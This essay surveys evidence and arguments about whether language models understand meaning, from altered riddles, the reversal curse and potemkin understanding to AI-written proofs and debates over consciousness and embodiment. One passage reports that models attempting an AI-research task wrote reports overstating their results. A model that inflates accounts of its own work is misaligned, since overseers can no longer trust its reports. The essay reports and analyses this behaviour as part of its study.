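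The word "enough" in the first step also matters, because understanding addition isn't enough to pass an arithmetic test printed too small to read. Failing that test is therefore no evidence against understanding addition.

### Riddles without a trick

Researchers often test for interpolation by changing a well-known puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

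Nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick.

Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers showed models the first 40% of each original riddle, some models completed as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. If a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

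The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers discarded human answers when the participant already knew the riddle, but this removed only 8 of the 600, so most participants had no remembered answer to mislead them. The models also had to answer without reasoning in text first. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar drop with 25 logic puzzles and 149 variants. The leading models, all from 2025 or earlier, were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often repeating a stock solution that no longer fitted. Asking them to think in a more structured way reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

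### The reversal curse

A model can also seem to know a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, which was the order used in training, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When it had learned facts with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

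They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When given the name of a parent it had identified, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

This is a failure to retrieve a fact from the weights, not a failure to understand that if A is B, then B is A. As Berglund and colleagues point out, GPT-4 has no trouble drawing that inference when the fact is in its prompt. People have a milder form of the problem. Most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, though someone who has just learned who composed a piece of music can normally name the composer when given the piece, and the piece when given the composer.

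The reversal curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

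These remedies may produce correct answers without teaching the model that the two statements express the same fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that could answer in both directions and found little sign of a single stored fact used for both. The models seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. For someone who thinks that understanding means seeing how facts are connected, this is a worse problem than the original failure, because the correct answers now hide the missing connection.

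### Potemkin understanding

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a model could pass the same exam without understanding the subject. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

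"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example (a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

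Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent by asking each one to write an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its earlier answer in 32% of cases, compared with only 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. R1 still misapplied concepts about as often as the others in the main test, so inconsistency can't fully explain these errors.

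The study's weak point is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who can define "sunk cost fallacy" misjudge real cases of it. Teachers regularly meet students who can recite a definition but not apply it. The models tested were also all from early 2025 or before, so the reported rates may not hold for current models.

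### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, from performance, which is what the speaker says. A tired speaker who makes a grammatical mistake still knows the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a model may fail at a task even though it has the relevant capacity.

Many language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". If the tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake reflects this limit on its input more than an inability to count.

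Other mistakes resemble ones that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Some models made a similar mistake with an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. When the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead, some models still answered "his mother". Grzankowski and colleagues think that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

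People also reason less well when logic conflicts with their beliefs, though few would conclude from this that people can't reason. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is plausible, and they find one well-known logic puzzle much easier when it is about catching underage drinkers than about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which language models showed the same effects.

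### Can these replies excuse any failure?

Someone who believes that language models understand meaning can explain away any failure by saying that something must have interfered. To offer more than an excuse, they have to name the interference and predict what will happen without it. For example, if a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" because it processes text as tokens rather than letters, it should count correctly when someone types the letters with spaces between them. If it still fails, the defender has to give up this explanation.

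*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with distances, prices and other distracting numbers added. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers then retested four of the models on cases where the model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. The models gave the right answer in more than 90% of these cases when the researchers pointed out the problem or asked about it without the distracting details. The researchers concluded that the models have the necessary common sense but that the framing suppresses it.

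This conclusion is too broad, because the second test covered only cases in which a model had already noticed the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, those were 13.2% of all requests. In another 41.1%, it never raised the problem, and the second test doesn't show whether it had the relevant knowledge in those cases. Wu and colleagues also chose requests that a model had already failed, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

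Li and colleagues identified a further difficulty. A model might answer "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be at the car wash, or because driving seems the safer recommendation in general. We can separate these explanations by asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understands the situation should now answer "walk".

One test uses 100 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair differ in a single fact. In one pair, the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. The score is the rate at which a model chooses the more demanding option when it is needed, minus the rate when it isn't. A model that always chose the demanding option would score 0.

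| | Demanding option when needed | When not needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect if we ask only the first kind of question. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most people agreed.

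Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. Six favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made them somewhat more likely to choose driving at every distance, but it should have made them choose driving regardless of distance. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving. But it favoured walking only weakly even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, and it followed the same pattern as the others, except that it leaned more towards driving from the start.

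Paired questions can also show that an apparent fix does not work. Wu and colleagues found that instructing models to check whether a request is feasible greatly improved their scores, but every request in that test was a trap, so a model that became more likely to call any request infeasible would have improved too. When Li and colleagues compared prompts using paired questions, only one of twelve comparisons showed an improvement.

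The distinction between competence and performance excuses failures at letter counting, but it only partly excuses failures on the car wash questions. On the paired versions of those questions, the strongest model does about as well as people, while others clearly respond to something other than the relevant facts.

Sceptics also need a clear standard for what counts as success. If a model solves a new puzzle, a sceptic can always reply that a similar one was probably in the training text. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has said how different a new question must be before a correct answer counts as evidence of understanding, and that people also do better on familiar kinds of question.

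### What the newest models still get wrong

The riddle and car-wash studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they don't show whether the newest models make the same mistakes. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) tested more recent models on 50 mazes. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model had solved more than 4. But neither model solved any of the 35 mazes that contained a switch and a gate. GPT-6 Astra solved three large mazes that took it 77 to 85 moves, so length was not the obstacle. Both models failed by applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object, much as a model might look for a trick in a riddle that no longer has one.

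Models also do badly on some visual tasks that people find easy, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of 85 such problems, Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. This may be closer to the "strawberry" case, because a model that can't take in the picture properly may still understand what a region is.

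### Proofs and failed inventions

These failures coexist with achievements that almost no person could match. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, and there are fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational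 complexity result of the year".

The proofs are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read, because there was no earlier proof to repeat. Lean can check versions of both, so we don't have to rely on anyone's impression that the reasoning sounds right. If understanding is a matter of ability, the proofs are about as strong as evidence of mathematical understanding can be. They are weaker evidence of reliability, since a successful proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, and they are almost no evidence about how models handle problems involving mazes or car washes.

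In the argument from brittleness, a failure counts against a capacity only if that capacity should have been enough for the task. If a model can't work out what a switch does in a maze, we should be less confident that it can make sense of unfamiliar objects, but we have hardly any reason to doubt that it understands a proof. The sensible conclusion is that models understand some subjects much better than others, and that their strengths come in combinations we don't usually see in people.

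In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a different kind of failure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human invention they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

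Most people who understand a field couldn't have invented the expert's method, so a model's failure to match it doesn't show that the model fails to understand the field. The models' reports also overstated what they had achieved, which is more revealing, because someone who understands an experiment should be able to tell whether it worked. The models may have misjudged their results, or training may have taught them to write reports that sound successful, and we can't tell which from the reports alone.

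### The argument from origins

Some critics would discount the successes too, because they think a model's output is no evidence of understanding. Developers train language models to imitate text by people who understand what they are writing about, so these critics expect the models' text to look as if its author understood it, whether or not the model does.

Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, a model's training history explains its behaviour, so we don't need understanding to explain it. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better, and often they don't compete. A model can learn to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is" by memorising the sentence or by learning a rule that also works for new names. Training rewards both, so we can't tell which the model did just from knowing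 that it learned by prediction.

The explanation from training is also uninformative, because it fits a model that passes every variant of a puzzle just as well as it fits one that fails them all. Critics who predict that a model will fail on altered puzzles rely on the further hypothesis that it learned shallow patterns, and researchers can test that hypothesis.

Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on sentences where the verb comes right after its subject. A model that had only learned to match neighbouring words should fail when other words separate the subject from the verb. The models still made the verb agree with the subject, so they had learned something more general than the training text required.

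The argument is right that imitation weakens some kinds of evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with real understanding would answer a common question well 95% of the time, and one that had learned only shallow patterns would do so 90% of the time. A good answer then barely changes the odds in favour of understanding, multiplying them by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If the shallow model would succeed on an altered version only 10% of the time, while the other would still succeed 95% of the time, a good answer multiplies the odds by 9.5. Fluent conversation about familiar subjects is therefore weak evidence of understanding, as critics say, but success where copying would usually fail is much stronger evidence, even though both models had the same kind of training.

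The second version of the argument holds that a model with the wrong training history can't understand anything. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model's text can't be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent what people want and believe because this helps it predict what they write, and that training on human ratings further encourages this. The critic has to show that this didn't happen, and the training history can't show it. The premise that models are trained only to imitate people is also out of date for models that developers reward for correct answers to maths problems, whether or not those answers resemble what a person would write.

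The argument from origins is much stronger when a model describes feelings. The training text contains many reports of pain, joy and boredom, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this plausibly explains, by itself, why a model can produce them. With a riddle, researchers can change a word and see whether the answer changes as it should, but it is much harder to think of a change that would distinguish a model that feels pain from one that has only been trained on descriptions of it.

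## Whether understanding needs consciousness or a body

If understanding includes a feeling, researchers can't show that a model understands by changing a word in a riddle, checking a proof or altering an activation. These methods reveal what a model can do and how it does it. Several philosophers and scientists think understanding requires more than this, but they disagree about what is missing.

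### The brain's causal powers

Searle thought that expecting understanding from a program was as odd as expecting milk from a computer simulation of the chemistry of lactation. In his view, a brain has "causal powers" that produce understanding, and a machine doesn't acquire them by running a program. These powers needn't affect behaviour. Searle thought they were essential because a belief that it is raining has content, and he held that the formal steps of a program can't produce content.

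But Searle never identified these powers, so we couldn't check whether a chip or a talking Martian had them. By contrast, we can test whether a liquid is milk without knowing where it came from.

Recent biology shows that a brain's activity depends closely on its materials. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth cites evidence that some neurons fire partly to stop harmful by-products of metabolism from building up. He also mentions nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes straight through cell membranes. He therefore doubts that surgeons could replace neurons with silicon devices one at a time without changing a patient's behaviour.

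That is a good objection to the thought experiment about gradual replacement, but it doesn't show that understanding depends on such details. Similarly, the heart releases a hormone that helps regulate blood pressure, but a mechanical pump that releases no hormone can still pump blood.

### What it feels like to understand

Searle believed that only beings capable of consciousness can have thoughts about anything, although he said in 1979 that he didn't know how to demonstrate it. Harnad thinks that the feeling of understanding a sentence is part of understanding it, along with having words connected to the world. Most of us notice a difference between hearing "the kettle is boiling" in our own language and in one we don't know. According to Harnad, the man in the Chinese room can tell that he doesn't understand Chinese because he lacks that feeling of understanding.

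In *Doing and Feeling*, a written conversation with a GPT chatbot, Harnad says that burglar alarms, like language models, detect and report their own internal states. Language models do it far more eloquently, but he regards this as one more thing they do, not as evidence that they feel anything.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Roger Penrose as saying that he doesn't know what "understanding" means, but that in normal usage it requires "some awareness".

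Normal usage is less clear than that. We say that people understand English even while they are in dreamless sleep. A student may feel lost in algebra but solve every new problem and explain why the method works, and a good teacher would tell her that she understands it better than she thinks. Harnad could answer that the sleeper can wake up and that the student is aware of the equations. But he would then require only that whoever understands be *capable* of consciousness, and no longer that each case of understanding come with its own feeling.

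People can also respond to some meanings without being aware of them. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it appeared, they flashed another number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, too briefly for people to notice. People answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. Later experiments found the effect even for hidden numbers that people had never been asked to judge, so people hadn't just learned to associate a shape with a button.

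Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, goes much further and holds that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, Masley says, they need only what Block calls access consciousness, meaning that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Harnad rejects Block's distinction and says that feeling is the only kind of consciousness. The experiments with hidden numbers don't settle this, because they tested very simple meanings in people who were awake. There is little good evidence that anyone can follow a long argument without being aware of it.

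People can also feel that they understand something when much of the understanding is missing. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked. This doesn't refute Harnad, who never said that the feeling was enough for understanding. But when people felt that they understood a device and couldn't fully explain it, they judged their understanding by what they could explain.

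### Meaning that nobody is aware of

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi think that Penrose and Searle confuse meaning with conscious access to meaning. They give the example of the mathematical concept of a group, which Évariste Galois helped to introduce in the nineteenth century. It had consequences that nobody was aware of then, and many were discovered only later. They conclude that meaning consists of relations among concepts, and that a system can understand by responding to those relations even if it experiences nothing. They agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blame its primitive rulebook, which contains no model of how concepts are related.

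The example of groups shows that an idea can have consequences nobody has noticed, but not that anything can understand those consequences without being conscious. The ideas in an algebra book have such consequences too. To distinguish a model from the book, we need evidence that the model uses the relations between ideas, such as the experiment in which changing a model's features for Texas changed the capital it named from Austin to Sacramento.

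They also report that the frequencies of words in human and AI-written texts fit a formula that physicists use for certain quantum particles. They take this as a sign that people and models organise meaning in similar ways, but they concede that a program that only pasted together old texts would fit the formula too.

Their account has more trouble with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. They say that when Mary first sees red, she gains a new way of accessing information but no additional meaning. But in a footnote they allow that she gains "a certain meaningful content", because perception sorts colours into categories. The footnote is more convincing, because someone who has never seen red or felt pain seems to be missing part of what those words mean to the rest of us. It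 is hard to say, though, what experience a person would need to understand "prime number".

They accept that people could reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings and use another word for what models do. This would be a choice about language, and experiments on models would have the same results either way.

### Why consciousness is not enough

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, asks instead whether being conscious would make a model understand what it wrote. He imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs but can't read them. The copier is conscious and draws every sign on purpose, but the signs mean something only to people who know the script. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness doesn't supply meaning, even together with the intention to carry out a task.

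The man in the Chinese room is another example, since he is conscious but knows no Chinese. Even if language models turned out to have experiences, they might understand the text they produce no better than the copier understands hieroglyphs.

Krzanowski thinks the copier isn't committed to what the signs say, and that understanding requires beliefs that can be right or wrong *for the system itself*. He denies that current models have such commitments, partly because training optimises probabilities. As with other arguments from the training objective, we can't infer from this what states the training has produced.

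### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland also made commitment central to understanding, and tried to explain why. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he says that a thought can't be about anything unless it can be wrong about it. In science, for example, when measurements contradict a theory, scientists have to try to resolve the conflict, and if they keep failing they may have to give up the theory. Someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Haugeland therefore thought that caring about the truth is part of what makes understanding possible.

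*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this condition to language models. But not everyone agrees that error depends on caring about the truth. On the theory that functions come from selection, a frog's brain state can be wrong about a lead pellet even though the frog doesn't care about the truth. Haugeland could reply that he was describing a kind of thought that, as far as we know, only people have.

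Haugeland was confident that computers can't take responsibility. He says people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer has to run whatever program has the highest priority. That is true of the chips, but a person's neurons can't refuse to follow the laws of physics either. A model can decline a request even though the chips carry out every step of its arithmetic. Haugeland would say that real refusal means deciding who one is, and he calls it "absurd, and even vile" to describe a person's conscience as a higher-priority rule. It is hard to know what evidence would show that a machine had decided who it is.

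Haugeland also thought that a reader needs a self to understand stories about people. According to the summary of his idea in *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, computers have no sense of self, and so no sense of experiences enlarging or diminishing it. The notes include a story about Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then breaks loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. A program might work out that the moon was never in the well, but on Haugeland's view it couldn't fully understand Khoja's pride.

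*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* replies that we might understand such concerns without reproducing the processes behind them, and that a program could simulate the concerns without having them. A historian who has never wanted a throne can explain why a prince fought for one. Haugeland's supporters could answer that the historian has at least wanted other things.

### Bodies and living things

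The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people differ from machines in having an active body involved in practical life, and that this involvement helps them see what matters in a situation. Haugeland illustrates the difficulty of judging what is relevant with the sentence "The box was in the pen." We normally take "pen" to mean a playpen because a box won't fit inside a fountain pen. But if the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny enough to fit. Early AI programs, which searched through stored facts, couldn't identify which facts were relevant.

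Language models use context to interpret ambiguous words without having a body, so this argument is weaker than it was. Some models still miss the one fact that matters in the car wash question, though. Dreyfus's view is more convincing about practical skills. Haugeland mentions knitting and riding a bicycle, which people can get better at only because the physical results show them when they have failed. A model that has only read about bicycles doesn't know how to ride one, but this is no reason to doubt that it understands a proof.

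Seth thinks that our experiences depend on our being alive, and that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense too. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. In Seth's account, a brain's first task is to keep its body alive, partly by predicting and regulating things like heart rate. He connects these predictions with emotions, in which things feel as if they are going well or badly.

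However, this is a theory of consciousness, and Seth separates consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. He mentions only in a footnote that language models might need bodies for genuine understanding, whether or not they need them for consciousness. Anyone who uses his theory to deny that machines understand also has to claim that understanding requires consciousness, which is the claim disputed with Harnad.

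The theory is also uncertain. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth says that he has no decisive argument for it and that it is a minority view. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Being alive isn't enough for understanding, since a bacterium is alive and presumably understands nothing. It also isn't obvious what the need to stay alive would add to someone's grasp of why 641 is prime.

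### Simulated rain and simulated addition

Searle and Seth both compare a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet. Some people answer that the rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth replies that this assumes a simulated person could feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

Seth accepts that a simulated computation is a real one, and a comment on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* gives the example of a calculator. Simulated rain leaves out the water, but a simulated calculator that adds 36 and 59 and gets 95 leaves nothing out, unless Lerchner is right that even addition needs a conscious observer. Understanding in the sense of an ability is more like addition than rain, because a valid proof is valid whatever produced it. Seth says something similar about intelligence, although he adds that computers can play chess without a humanlike understanding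 of the game.

What a system's internal states are about depends on how the system is connected to the world. A program that simulates a tourist in an invented city has no thoughts about Manhattan. But if a model is connected to Manhattan through its training text or a camera, that connection is real rather than simulated.

Nobody knows whether feeling depends on metabolism or on the right pattern of computation. If it depends on metabolism, a program that only calculates what metabolism does would leave out something essential, just as a simulation of rain leaves out the water. The program might leave out nothing if feeling depends on the right pattern of computation.

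"Simulation" is also a misleading word for a language model. Meteorologists write a weather program to reproduce the behaviour of air and water, but developers don't build language models by copying a brain's activity step by step. A pocket calculator can add without copying how a person does sums.

### What follows for moral status

Many philosophers think that conscious beings matter morally because they can suffer. Seth warns that if people created conscious AI, they might cause suffering on a huge scale without recognising it. Understanding alone doesn't create this risk, because a model might understand tax law perfectly and feel nothing. Suffering doesn't require much understanding either, since a mouse caught in a trap can be in pain while understanding very little about the trap.

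Evidence that a model understands proofs is therefore not evidence that we can hurt it, and a good argument that it feels nothing wouldn't show that it doesn't understand them. People easily confuse understanding with feeling. Seth worries that users who feel that a chatbot is conscious will believe that it really understands and cares about them, and will be more likely to follow its bad advice. If they protect a chatbot that feels nothing, they may neglect people and animals that can feel. He also thinks that ignoring a chatbot's apparent feelings could make people more callous towards real ones.

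Consciousness may not be the only thing that matters morally. Seth mentions that Robert Long and colleagues have suggested it could be wrong to frustrate an AI system's preferences even if the system isn't conscious. Understanding could then matter indirectly, because a system has to understand something about its future to have preferences about it.

If understanding includes a feeling, as Harnad defines it, then any model that understands also feels something and may deserve moral concern. But nobody could then use a model's answers alone to establish that it understands, however good the answers were.
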